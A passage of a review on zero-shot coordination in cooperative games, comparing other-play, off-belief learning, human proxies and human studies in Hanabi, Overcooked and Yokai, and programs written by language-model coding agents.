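If all ten levers are worth 1 point, no training method can do better than one match in ten between players who cannot communicate. To do better, they have to coordinate after they meet. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, study a version in which two agents must pick the same one of five cards. People might solve this by watching each other's eyes. The researchers give each agent a rough equivalent, a map of where its partner's network is attending. The agents have seven steps to look at the cards before they choose.

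Other-play agents without the attention map matched no more often than chance, even with their own training partners, and high-entropy agents did no better than chance with strangers. Agents trained with other-play and the map matched 87% of the time with their own partners and 82% with strangers. They also needed an extra training signal that rewarded them for attending to the cards their partners would look at next. Without that signal, they could exchange attention maps but still matched no more often than chance.

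Only the new agents could observe their partners at all before choosing, so the comparison is not like-for-like. The result still shows that agents can learn a way of reaching agreement that works with strangers, even when they cannot agree on an answer beforehand. All the partners were artificial. A person has no attention map to share, though a camera could perhaps track her gaze.

### People use the labels

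People can also choose among otherwise identical levers by pulling the first one, the red one, or the one nearest the door. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices *focal points*. His best-known example is two friends who lose each other in New York and have to guess where to meet. People who share a culture often think of the same place, even though no symmetry of the map singles it out.

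In 2020, Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded focal points by defining zero-shot coordination as coordination between players who share no meaningful labels. In Shah's game of heads or tails, other-play would therefore treat the two words as interchangeable and win half the time, even with a person whose habits are known.

These methods face a serious objection when the partner is human. By the meta-equilibrium result, other-play is the best reply to a partner who also uses other-play, but a person in a kitchen task has not optimised for zero-shot coordination. She has her own labels, habits and expectations, and an agent can learn about these only from information about people, which the formal problem excludes.

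Hanabi players rely on more than the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measured how much more in 425 two-player games from a public website. For each card played, they calculated the chance that it would fail given only that literal information. If a card has eight equally likely possibilities and three are playable, the literal risk is 5/8. The cards people played had an average literal risk of 31.4%, but only 5.3% failed. The researchers call this difference, about 26 percentage points, the *convention gap*.

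On the same turns, the card with the lowest literal risk would have failed 15.6% of the time. People were often right to choose a card that looked more dangerous on the facts alone. (The website's community publishes its own system of conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller gap.)

The gap was 1.6 points for level-1 agents in off-belief learning. Such an agent would miss most of what an experienced human partner was trying to convey.

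### Could literal play still suit people?

These methods could help agents coordinate with people even though people aren't trained the way the agents are. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu and colleagues argue that people can fall back on sharing plain facts with an unfamiliar partner, and that in experiments across many games, people reason only a few steps deep about each other. A person who doesn't know an agent's habits can still understand a message that a card is green. An agent that starts from facts and adds a few layers of inference may therefore be easier to understand than one that has invented a code.

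The convention gap offers some support. It rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 12.4 at level 2 and 21.7 at level 5, close to the figure for human pairs. Higher-level agents also scored better with a program that imitates human players. But a similar gap doesn't mean the agents and people use the same conventions. Fukushima and colleagues point out that a partner who simply tends to hint playable cards will also produce a gap.

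The small human test of other-play also fits this view. Hu and colleagues' other-play agents tended to use a colour hint either to tell the partner to save a card or to prepare for a later hint about rank. Experienced players don't usually do this, but the researchers found it easy to follow.

However, people sometimes read more into a fact than it states. Fukushima and colleagues analysed an older set of 2,040 games in which people played with one of three hand-written bots. Two of the bots chose hints by reasoning about how the person would interpret them. The third, called Outer, gave informative hints without considering this. With all three bots, people played cards that had about a 40% chance of failing based on the literal information alone. These plays failed 14% and 18% of the time with the first two bots, but 34% of the time with Outer. Cards played straight after a hint failed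 31% of the time with Outer, compared with about 8% with the other bots.

People seem to have assumed that Outer's hints pointed to cards they should play. A level-1 agent communicates better than Outer because it chooses hints based on what a literal-minded partner could do with them. But if it plans to give two hints about a card, a person might still play the card after the first. People can easily interpret literal play only if they know that the agent means nothing more than it says, and someone who has just met the agent has no way to know this.

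## Do scores with simulated partners predict play with real people?

Testing an agent with a copy of itself can't reveal the points lost when a person reads too much into the agent's hints. But testing with people is slow and expensive, so researchers mostly test with artificial partners. The partners in published results fall into four groups, and a high score means something different with each.

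| Measure | Partner | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-play between seeds | An agent from another run of the same algorithm | Separate runs end up with compatible habits |
| Held-out agents | Agents that other methods produced | The agent copes with this particular collection |
| Human proxy | A program built from human play | The agent suits the recorded players, as far as the program resembles them |
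| Live people | Participants in a study | The agent suits these people, in this game, for as long as the study lasted |

### Agents that suit each other

Chirra and colleagues tested several kinds of Hanabi agent with the first three kinds of partner. They used four trained agents of each kind in two-player games. The human proxies in the table learned from recordings of people playing, and Hanabi enthusiasts wrote the Will-Hanabi bot to follow their published conventions.

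| Training | Self-play | Between seeds | Human proxies | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play (PPO) | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| High-entropy PPO | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6 | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

High-entropy training, which gives agents a large bonus for unpredictability while they learn, added almost nine points to cross-play scores between seeds. With the human proxies, the same agents scored about two points less than ordinary self-play agents. That difference could be chance, because the ordinary self-play average has a standard error of 1.54, but there is no sign that high-entropy training improved play with a human-like partner.

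The standard error for the high-entropy agents is only 0.09. Their training runs had settled on nearly the same way of playing, so all four agents did about equally badly with the proxies. Ordinary self-play agents learn a different convention in each run, and some of these conventions happen to work better with the proxies than others.

The two versions of off-belief learning give a clearer example, because their standard errors with the proxies are both below 0.2. Level 6 scored slightly better than level 4 in cross-play between seeds but almost five points worse with the proxies. The extra levels may not be the cause, since the two versions also use different learning algorithms. Still, a developer who chose between them by their cross-play scores would have picked the version that did worse with the proxies.

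An algorithm can score well in cross-play between seeds and still coordinate poorly with people, because that score doesn't depend on what people do. If every run learned to use a red hint to mean "discard your oldest card", the agents would understand each other perfectly but confuse any partner who didn't know that convention.

The last column also gives reason for caution about human stand-ins. The level-4 agents scored 19.70 with the proxies but 5.19 with the Will-Hanabi bot, although both stand-ins draw on the conventions of the same community. This may be because the bot applies fixed rules, while the proxies learned from people who mix conventions and make exceptions. Chirra and colleagues deliberately excluded other held-out agents, arguing that a pool of partners can be varied and unfamiliar without resembling anyone the agent will meet in the real world.

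### Building a stand-in from 100,000 games

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduced the proxies as a standard, inexpensive substitute for tests with people. The researchers collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from a public Hanabi website, and built two proxies for two-player games and two for three-player games. The proxies run on the researchers' server, and anyone who wants to test an agent must register the experiment in advance and then gets a single run of 1,000 games. This makes it hard to tune an agent to the proxies' quirks. The researchers released only 3,079 of the recorded games, to encourage methods that need little human data.

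They built each proxy in two steps. The first was behaviour cloning, using a network with memory of the game so far. The clones predicted human moves fairly well but played poorly. When playing with copies of themselves, the two-player clones lost all their lives in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player clones in 76% and 66%.

The second step was reinforcement learning, in which each clone played with copies of itself while staying close to its original behaviour. The training minimised

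(1 − λ) · L + λ · D(π_clone, π),

where L is the usual PPO loss, which falls as the policy learns to score, and D, as in the Diplomacy agent Diplodocus, measures how far the new policy π has moved from the clone. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. After this step, all four proxies lost fewer than 0.4% of their games, and the two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points with their own copies.

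Reinforcement learning might have made the proxies stronger by making them less human, so Dizdarević and colleagues ran three checks:

- They paired the proxies with the original clones. Games tended to go either very well or very badly, and the median scores were high. The researchers concluded that the proxies had kept the clones' conventions, and that the failures came from the clones' brittleness.
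- They asked the proxies to predict human moves in games that the clones had not seen in training. The two-player proxies' favourite move matched the human one 63% of the time, which was 3 and 8 percentage points less often than the clones managed. The human move was among the proxies' top four choices 95% of the time.
- They compared two habits. People gave a hint on 47% of the turns when they could, and the two-player proxies did so on 45% and 48%. People and proxies also knew about equally much about the cards they played.

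These checks show that the proxies resemble people playing with each other. An agent under test may play unlike anyone in the recordings, and a person paired with it might switch to simpler hints or stop trusting the hints she gets. The proxies' moves depend on their partner's earlier moves, so their play can change after a surprising one, but the recordings contain little evidence about how a person would react.

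The recordings may also leave out many games that went badly. Bard and colleagues noticed that people playing Hanabi online often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach. The released two-player games average 23.37 points, and the lowest score is 13. The challenge gives zero to a team that runs out of lives, so none of these games ended that way.

Dizdarević and colleagues write that the ultimate validation would be for people to play with the proxies and compare the experience with playing with other people. They left this for future work, and until someone does it, scores with the proxies remain untested as predictions of play with people.

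### How much is human data worth?

The challenge's first two-player results cover agents that used no human data, agents that used the 1,858 released two-player games, and a reference agent that used the full collection.

| Agent | Human games | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a clone | Released games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 16 |
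| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| Clone refined in the same way as the proxies | Released games | 12.76 | 15 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 |
| Clone | Released games | 2.12 | 0 |
| *Reference: best response to a clone* | *All games* | *22.59* | *23* |
| *Reference: proxies with their own copies* | *All games* | *22.76* | *23* |

Off-belief learning, which used no human data, beat every agent that learned from the released games. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot make good use of a small set of human games.

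The clone was a very poor partner, yet an agent trained to play with a clone came second. In the challenge's other test, predicting the moves in unseen human games, the clone had the best score and the agent trained to play with a clone had one of the worst. An agent can evidently predict people well and still play very badly with them, because one bad move at the wrong time loses the game.

With the full collection of games, the score of the best response to a clone rose from 19.41 to 22.59, almost matching the proxies' own score. This is weaker evidence for collecting more human data than it appears, because the agent's training partner and the proxies learned from the same games. The agent may have learned the peculiarities of these recordings and of programs that imitate them, as well as facts about people in general. Carroll and colleagues split their Overcooked recordings in two to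 reduce this problem. Dizdarević and colleagues list the full-data agent only as a gold standard, and its lead of about 1.5 points over off-belief learning might shrink or disappear in play with real people.

So in Hanabi, these ways of using a small amount of human data worked less well than a good method that used none. The comparison wasn't controlled, since the off-belief agent had a memory and the best response to a clone didn't. The value of the other 99,000 games is still unknown, because the only test used proxies made from those same games.

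The middle of the table is also less certain than it looks. Several entries come from a single trained agent, including ordinary self-play at 10.16, whereas Chirra and colleagues' four ordinary self-play agents averaged 13.60 with the same proxies. The order of the agents also changes in three-player games, where the refined clone scored 14.03 and the best response to a clone scored 11.89. The researchers didn't test off-belief learning in those games because they had no trained three-player version.

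### Zero points for a lost game

Average Hanabi scores also depend on whether a lost game scores zero. Lost games score zero in the results of Dizdarević and colleagues and of Chirra and colleagues, but not in the human test of other-play. Chirra and colleagues note that they also don't score zero in two earlier papers on language models.

Whether a lost game counts as zero or keeps its points can greatly change the average score. People lost 45% of their games with the other-play bot and averaged 15.75 points. If lost games had counted as zero, that average could have been at most 0.55 × 25 = 13.75, even with a perfect score in every other game. With the self-play bot, people lost 85% of their games, so their average of 9.15 would have fallen to at most 3.75. The other-play bot would still have scored higher, but averages computed under different rules should not appear in the same table.

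When lost games count as zero, the median is useful alongside the mean. In the challenge, other-play and fictitious co-play have almost the same mean, but other-play's median is three points higher. Other-play seems to do better in a typical game but to score zero more often.

### Conventions or lack of practice?

Two agents from different training runs may do badly together because one of them is poor at the game or because their conventions clash. An agent can also fail because its partner leads it into a situation it has never practised, even when their conventions don't clash.

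Gessler and colleagues show this with a variant of the cat-and-dog game. Alice sees the animal and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. He can always be right by checking whether the number is odd or even, whichever button Alice presses. But self-play agents failed with strangers, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

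To find out how much of the trouble in Overcooked is of this kind, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents for each layout as follows:

1. All the agents play with each other, and the researchers save every tenth state of the kitchen.
2. Each agent then trains with its own copy, but starts every game from one of the saved states, chosen at random.
3. The researchers repeat both steps ten times, keeping the total amount of training the same as for ordinary self-play.

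Agents never train with each other. Each one only continues from situations that other pairs reached. The table lists self-play scores first, then scores between agents from different seeds.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play | Self-play from saved states |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 277 / 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
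| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

Separately trained agents already worked well together in the first two Overcooked layouts. In the other three, practice from more varied states raised their joint scores by 55 to 102 points. Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures in Overcooked come mostly from poor *state coverage*, meaning that agents practised in too few of the situations they might meet. They therefore consider the game unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination.

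The evidence is strongest for Forced Coordination, where the gap between the two scores shrank from 61 points to 8. In Coordination Ring it shrank only from 118 to 71, so there may still be a real clash over which way to go round. The ten agents also shared one collection of saved states, so they were less independent than agents from ten separate developers would be.

State coverage also matters with people, since a few stray plates could stall the 2019 agents. The original kitchens may still be a fair test of whether an agent can cope with a human partner, even if they are a poor test of whether agents can settle on compatible conventions.

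Scores between agents trained from different seeds also vary widely from paper to paper. For ordinary self-play agents in Forced Coordination, Kang and colleagues report a score of 10 between seeds, while Gessler and colleagues report 138, although the agents in both papers scored about 200 with their own partners. Training details evidently matter so much that scores can be safely compared only within one paper.

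### Kitchens with a hidden recipe

In response to these findings, Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 so that wide practice would no longer be enough. Each cook sees only a limited distance. There are several ingredients, and the game picks a recipe at random and shows it on an indicator that only a nearby cook can read. The cooks can also start from random positions. The random recipes and starting positions stop a pair from memorising the whole game.

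The new layouts come in three types, each with a simple version and a harder one:

- In *grounded coordination*, one cook can see the recipe and the other has to prepare it. The first cook can press a button that shows the recipe to both, but this costs points. Partners who trained together can avoid the cost with a private code, such as leaving a certain ingredient on the counter. Strangers should use the button.
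- In *test-time protocol formation*, there is no such button, but both cooks find out whether a delivered dish was right. Strangers have to try out a signal, see whether it worked and keep using it if it did. No fixed habit is enough.
- In *demo cook*, there is neither a button nor feedback. The cook who knows the recipe puts the first ingredient in the pot, and the other has to understand this as a demonstration.

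In the first type, one cook knows which dish will earn points and the other has to find out, much as in ChefWorld.

The next table gives results for the simple versions, again with self-play scores first and scores between seeds second. Scores can be negative because players lose points for wrong dishes.

| Layout | Self-play | Saved states | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
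| Grounded coordination | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Test-time protocol | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Demo cook | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |

Starting from saved states helped a lot in the demonstration kitchen, but it left strangers with negative scores in the other two. When Gessler and colleagues watched the games, they saw agents wait for a signal that never came or deliver the wrong dish again and again. (Agents whose policies a language model wrote as code have since done far better, as Chirra and colleagues found.)

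OvercookedV2 is therefore a better test of whether separately trained programs can agree on what a signal means. Gessler and colleagues didn't test it with people. They treat cross-play as an inexpensive and effective substitute because, like Chirra and colleagues, they doubt that an agent will succeed with people if it fails with partners trained from other random seeds.

### When people change the ranking

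Kang and colleagues tested that reasoning by pairing the same kinds of agent with other seeds and with 40 people. The first column below gives the agents' average score with other seeds across the five original kitchens. The second gives the average number of soups delivered in a one-minute game with a person.

| Training | Between seeds (points) | With people (soups) |
|---|---|---|
| State blocking | 279 | 2.9 |
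| Fictitious co-play | 224 | 1.4 |
| Ordinary self-play | 154 | 1.2 |
| GAMMA | 153 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 126 | 2.6 |
| Maximum entropy | 108 | 2.1 |

State blocking came first on both measures, but the order of the other methods is nearly reversed. E3T and maximum-entropy training had the lowest scores between seeds but did better with people than any other earlier method. The unusually high scores on Asymmetric Advantages weigh heavily in the first column, but even without them, fictitious co-play leads E3T by 160 to 102.

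This casts doubt on the idea that agents need high cross-play between seeds to work well with people. One possible explanation is that two E3T agents from different runs have conflicting habits that neither changes, while a person notices the agent's habit and works around it. E3T's tolerance of mistakes may also matter more with human partners.

Kang and colleagues also tested the agents with a proxy cloned from the 2019 Overcooked recordings. State blocking scored highest in all five kitchens, both with the proxy and with people, so scores with the proxy correctly predicted which method would do best with people.

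A proxy was less reliable in *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026), which tested four kinds of agent with learned human models and with people. The four were fictitious co-play, maximum-entropy training, HSP (whose training partners have their own preferences) and COLE (which aims to fix the pairings in which an agent fails to cooperate). Each cell gives average points with the proxy, then with people.

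| Agent | Counter Circuit | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| HSP | 160 / 41 | 180 / 61 |
| Maximum entropy | 140 / 50 | 180 / 44 |
| COLE | 100 / 76 | 200 / 57 |
| Fictitious co-play | 100 / 23 | 120 / 35 |

In Counter Circuit, the order of the first three agents reverses when people replace the proxy. A developer who relied on the proxy would have chosen HSP, but people scored nearly twice as much with COLE. In Forced Coordination, the proxy scored higher with COLE, while people scored slightly higher with HSP. Fictitious co-play ranked last or joint last with both kinds of partner.

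The main study had only 31 participants, and the paper gives no margins of error for these averages, so some of the reversals may be noise. Together with Kang and colleagues' results, the averages suggest that a proxy can identify an agent that is much better or much worse than the rest, but is unreliable for ranking agents with similar scores.

### Good scores with a partner nobody likes

People may also dislike working with an agent that scores well. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, the hand-written program that tracks what the other players publicly know. The participants didn't know which partner was which, and the researchers varied the order.

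Scores with the two partners didn't differ significantly (p = 0.71), but players clearly preferred SmartBot on almost every question, including how well they understood it and how much they trusted it. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, players found the learned agent unpredictable and unreliable and disliked it even when the team scored well. Players' ratings of how well the team was playing had a correlation of only about 0.28 with the score.

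The same paper lists published results for earlier agents, which show how poorly self-play scores predict scores with people. A rule-based program called Intentional AI averaged 12.6 with its own copies and 15.0 with people. Other-play averaged 24.1 with its own copies and 15.8 with people. The researchers warn that conditions differed between the studies, which may well have treated lost games differently.

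Siu, Peña and colleagues ran a much larger experiment for *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025). They looked for measurements taken on agents alone that would predict what people think of them. Each of 241 people played four games with each of two agents, from a set of eight kinds, and rated each agent's teamwork out of 35.

Agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings, the best evidence so far that people can be comfortable with the fairly literal style of play it produces. Other-play and a related method, Any-Play, had the highest average scores with a pool of other programs but got low ratings. SmartBot's ratings were about the same as other-play's, so the strong preference for SmartBot in the 2021 study may be partly due to that study's small group of mostly experienced players.

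The researchers then calculated how closely each measurement followed the ratings. The figures below leave out an agent that moved at random, because it played so badly that it would dominate the comparison.

| Measurement | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| Score with the person | 0.20 |
| Self-play score | 0.17 |
| Cross-play between seeds (learned agents only) | 0.23 |
| Score with a pool of other programs | 0.05 (not significant) |
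| Variety of actions | 0.30 |
| How strongly the agent's moves influence its partner's | 0.33 |

Siu and colleagues point out that cross-play between seeds predicted the ratings better than the score with the actual person did. The difference is tiny, though, and the two figures come from different sets of agents. The comparison also includes only seven kinds of agent, so each agent-only measurement has few distinct values, however many people give ratings. One unusual agent could change these correlations a lot.

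The result for the pool of programs matters more because many papers rely on this held-out measure. The pool contained several agents closely related to the other-play agent, which may have inflated that agent's average score. Researchers choose the held-out agents, and their choice can determine which agent looks best.

The players also had a button to mark a partner's move as questionable. When they pressed it after the agent played a card, 43% of the time the agent had enough information to identify the card as unplayable. Such mistakes are rare but conspicuous. In the researchers' analysis, a one-percentage-point increase in how often an agent discarded a card it could have identified as playable was associated with a nine-point drop in its rating. No agent except the random one made this mistake in more than about half a percent of its moves, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but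 the direction is plausible. People react differently to a baffling move and a harmless one even when both lose the same number of points, and an average score doesn't capture that difference.

Each study so far has used its own questions. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops common scales for how cooperative a partner seems, using data from 409 people in three studies. In one of the studies, 94 people played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. Including a human partner is useful because it shows how high a rating an agent could realistically get.

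### Who is doing the work?

In Counter Circuit, one cook can make every soup alone while the other stands aside. A person who does this with a useless agent still gets a respectable score, which is credited to both of them. Biswas and colleagues therefore measure how often the two cooks use each other's actions.

They describe each action by its *preconditions*, which must hold before a cook can take it, and its *effects*, which hold afterwards. Putting an onion on the counter has the effect that an onion is on the counter. Picking it up has that same fact as a precondition. Two actions by different cooks are *interdependent* if

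add(a) ⊆ pre(b),

where add(a) is the set of facts that the earlier action makes true and pre(b) is the set of facts that the later one needs. The handover is *constructive* if the object ends up contributing to the goal and doesn't just go back and forth. An onion that one cook puts on the counter and the other puts in the pot counts. It doesn't count if the first cook later gets the same onion back.

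In Forced Coordination, the score and the number of constructive handovers had a correlation of 0.81, which is unsurprising because neither cook can make a soup without the other. The correlation was 0.19 in Counter Circuit, where the cooks can choose whether to help each other, so a high score there is a poor indicator of whether the pair worked together.

Biswas and colleagues also counted how often the agents failed to respond when a person put something within reach. The agents ignored between 70% and 98% of these opportunities in Counter Circuit, and roughly 40% in Forced Coordination. Some of these opportunities may not have been offers, since a person might put down an onion only to free her hands. But the agents did no better with a program that always passed onions across the counter. With this partner, COLE averaged 0.6 constructive handovers a game, whereas a cook who followed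 the same plan would have managed about 4.4.

One response is to reward agents for handovers during training. When Biswas and colleagues did this with three of the methods, the agents made more constructive handovers and scored about as well as before, but the researchers didn't test the new agents with people. More handovers are not always better, since a person who likes to work alone might be annoyed by an agent that keeps passing her onions. The handover count is most useful alongside the score, because it can show that the person did nearly all the work.

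### Failures too rare for a study to catch

Tests with people can also miss serious faults. Kang and colleagues' participants played 35 games each, for a total of 200 games with each of the seven methods. A fault that ruins one game in a thousand has about an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of never appearing in 200 games. Over a million games with real users, it would ruin about a thousand.

Knott and colleagues ran into a related problem when they tried to measure robustness with people in Overcooked. Human behaviour varied so much that they would have needed enormous samples to learn anything. This is why they turned to small tests with an obvious right answer, which they modelled on the *unit tests* of software engineering. They sorted the tests into three types:

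- Some test whether an agent can handle an unusual kitchen. For example, it may start with a useless object in its hands.
- Some test whether it can handle an awkward partner, such as one who blocks a dispenser, so that the agent has to fetch what it needs from a counter.
- Some require memory. If the partner hasn't moved for a while, the agent should take over the partner's jobs, but it can't tell from a single moment that the partner has stopped playing.

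None of the trained agents passed more than 65% of the tests. A hand-designed planning program passed 86% of the first type, 95% of the second and 75% of the third, so the tests were not unreasonably hard. The experiment with varied starting states showed that average scores can miss such weaknesses.

Unit tests cover only the problems somebody has thought of, and even a perfect result wouldn't prove that an agent is safe to work with. Knott and colleagues looked for more problems by playing with the agents and doing things most people wouldn't do. They also wrote several versions of each test, with the cooks and objects in slightly different positions, because a trained agent may handle one version and fail another that looks the same to a person.

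## Can general-purpose language models coordinate with unfamiliar partners?

The agents described so far learned each game from scratch, either by playing it or by imitating people who played it. A general-purpose language model has already been trained on a large amount of human writing, and researchers can describe to it in words both the game and the conventions its partner follows. At first, these advantages did little to improve coordination.

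### Early failures

In 2025, Dizdarević and colleagues tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by describing each Hanabi position to it and asking for a move. It averaged 5.43 points out of 25 with the two-player human proxies. Adding a description of the *H-group conventions*, the published system that the recorded players used, raised the average to 9.91, compared with 21.04 for off-belief learning. With either prompt, DeepSeek-R1 scored zero in at least half of its two-player games. Its three-player averages with the two prompts were 14.38 and 14.62, slightly above every other agent that kept to the challenge's data limits, but that comparison didn't include off-belief learning. DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games, while the other agents played 1,000.

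A low score in Hanabi could come from poor planning or poor memory as well as poor coordination. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues therefore used nine tiny games in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026). They asked some models to choose one move at a time and others to write a complete program in a single attempt. They told the models that their partners would be developed independently and asked them to score highly with such partners.

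One game was a version of the cat-and-dog game, in which Alice can use a light to signal which animal is present or give up 5 points to remove the barrier. Programs from five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 9.75 points when paired with copies of themselves, but −0.51 when paired with programs from other models. Removing the barrier would have earned 5 points, and even ending the game immediately would have earned 1.

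The programs failed because they used conflicting signals. Some matched the list "cat, dog" to the list "on, off" in order, so "on" meant cat. Others numbered the light's states, with 0 for off and 1 for on, so "off" meant cat. Models that chose their moves directly also used conflicting signals. Gemini 3 Pro treated the choice as arbitrary and used "on" for cat, while GPT-5.2 used "on" for dog on the grounds that a light is a natural warning of a dog.

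The models didn't even have a reliable convention of their own. Before GPT-5.2 was told that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the barrier about 75% of the time. Afterward, it almost always turned the light on, whichever animal it saw, so the signal carried no information.

Labels sometimes helped. In a small card game with two equally good codes worth 10 points and a safe option worth 8, programs from different models averaged 9.53 because nearly all of them matched moves A and C to cards 1 and 2 in order. In another version, only the reverse matching could earn 10 every time, but some programs still followed the alphabet, and the average dropped to 6.48. Alphabetical order can also change with the language, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

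Hayler and colleagues then gave all the models the same short written principles for rejecting any plan that relied on a signal they could swap for an equivalent one, or on roles the players could exchange. The average score between different models in the cat-and-dog game rose from −0.51 to 4.46. But the principles made the models too cautious in a ten-round version, where partners have time to establish a code. Two models choosing their own moves had averaged 96 and 83 with copies of themselves. With the principles, both took the safe option every round and scored 50.

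Newer models do not reliably solve the problem. When choosing moves directly, Claude Opus 5 removed the barrier in 74% of trials when it reasoned at length and in none when it reasoned briefly. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in at most 11% of trials, far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

### Writing a program and testing it

Chirra and colleagues got much better results in November 2026 with stronger models and a different procedure. They used *coding agents*, which are language models with tools for writing, running and revising programs. Each run goes as follows:

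1. The coding agent receives the rules, a description of what each player can see and do, and a template for the program. It has no internet access and cannot read the game's source code.
2. It has up to two hours to write a program and improve it. The official evaluator pairs the program only with its own copy.
3. The coding agent chooses the version that it expects to do best with partners from other runs, which it never meets.
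4. The finished program plays without any further calls to the language model. Each player in the game uses only its own observations and its own memory.

Each run improves a program and leaves the language model unchanged, so the researchers can read the resulting program and see how it works. They made six programs with each model, starting every run in a fresh session with differently worded instructions.

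The instructions say that a high self-play score isn't the goal, and they warn against private conventions that work only when both players run the same program. This guidance is close to the shared principles that Hayler and colleagues tested. Strict zero-shot coordination allows it because designers may agree on a general method in advance, but the coding agents didn't have to discover for themselves that private conventions are a bad idea.

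The agents could also write their own test partners. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 wrote several cooks that interpreted signals differently, without training any of them, and found that some misinterpreted its program's signals. It then made the program switch to another signal when the cook left the pot empty or added the wrong ingredient. It also tested half-speed partners to check that slowness alone didn't trigger a harmful switch.

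### Kitchens with hidden recipes

In OvercookedV2, one cook often knows a recipe that the other needs. The table gives average scores for partners from separate runs. The second column gives the best score by any trained method in each kitchen, and the last three give scores for programs written by language models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Luna are both OpenAI models, but Luna is much weaker.

| Layout | Best trained method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
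|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo cook, simple | 112 (saved states) | 191 | 196 | 85 |
| Demo cook, wide | 62 (other-play) | 211 | 203 | 110 |
| Grounded coordination, simple | 46 (fictitious co-play) | 137 | 134 | 82 |
| Grounded coordination, ring | 83 (maximum entropy) | 150 | 130 | 105 |
| Test-time protocol, simple | 7 (GAMMA) | 155 | 172 | 8 |
| Test-time protocol, wide | 23 (fictitious co-play) | 177 | 218 | 4 |

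The two stronger models beat every trained method in all six kitchens, usually by a wide margin. Their scores also fell little when their programs were paired with programs from other runs instead of their own copies. In the simple demonstration kitchen, for example, Fable's programs averaged 200 with their own copies and 196 with each other. The largest drop for either model was Astra's in the wide test-time kitchen, from an average of 214 to 177.

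The test-time kitchens, where strangers must establish a signal as they play, are the most impressive case. One of Astra's programs puts a marker on a counter and records which ingredient its partner then adds to the pot. It reuses markers that produced the right dish and tries another if nothing happens. When the same program plays the other cook, it treats a signal that changes after cooking has begun as a correction and can set the unwanted dish aside instead of delivering it. Both players can therefore adjust to each other during the game.

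In the grounded kitchens, the programs use the button that shows the recipe to both cooks. One of Astra's programs estimates how quickly its partner adds ingredients and times its button presses to avoid a penalty for showing the recipe before the partner can use it.

This is much the same choice as removing the barrier in the cat-and-dog game. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely removed the barrier when choosing its own moves, yet its programs averaged 129 between runs in the simple grounded kitchen. The warning against private conventions may explain part of the difference. Players in the kitchen also have a whole game to recover from a misunderstanding, whereas Alice has only one move.

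### Grouping hidden cards in Yokai

In Yokai, players try to arrange face-down coloured cards so that each colour forms one connected group. On each turn, a player secretly looks at two cards, moves one, and reveals or places a hint about colours. A player who thinks the arrangement is finished can end the game. Since players can't tell each other what they saw, a move can serve as a message. For example, if your partner looks at two cards and moves one next to the other, the cards may be the same colour.

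One of Astra's programs makes this inference but keeps it separate from its direct observations. It uses the guess to plan moves and decide which cards to check. It ends the game only when direct evidence shows that every group is complete.

Chirra and colleagues tested three versions of the game, which differ in the number of cards and in whether players have perfect memory. In the easiest version, with nine cards and perfect memory, other-play scored highest among the trained methods when agents from different training runs played together, averaging 4.8, while Astra averaged 7.3 and Fable 7.0. With imperfect memory, no trained method scored above 0.3, while Astra averaged 6.5 and Fable 6.9. With sixteen cards, Astra and Fable both averaged 8.0, and ordinary self-play scored zero.

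Pairs of people averaged 5.7 in the nine-card game with imperfect memory. This is only a rough reference, since it comes from 25 games and has a standard error of 0.5. It also measures only how well people play with each other, and a program that keeps perfect notes could outscore them and still be a confusing partner.

### Pairing models from different companies

Six programs from one model are less independent than six agents trained from different random seeds, because the programs all come from the same trained network and may share its tendencies even if every run starts afresh. Pairing programs from different companies' models is a harder test.

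In OvercookedV2 and Yokai, programs written by different language models scored higher together on average than the best published score that a trained method had achieved between its own seeds. This held in every configuration that Chirra and colleagues tested. Astra and Fable made the strongest pair. Some other pairs did noticeably worse together than each model's programs did with copies of themselves.

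### Giving the conventions in words

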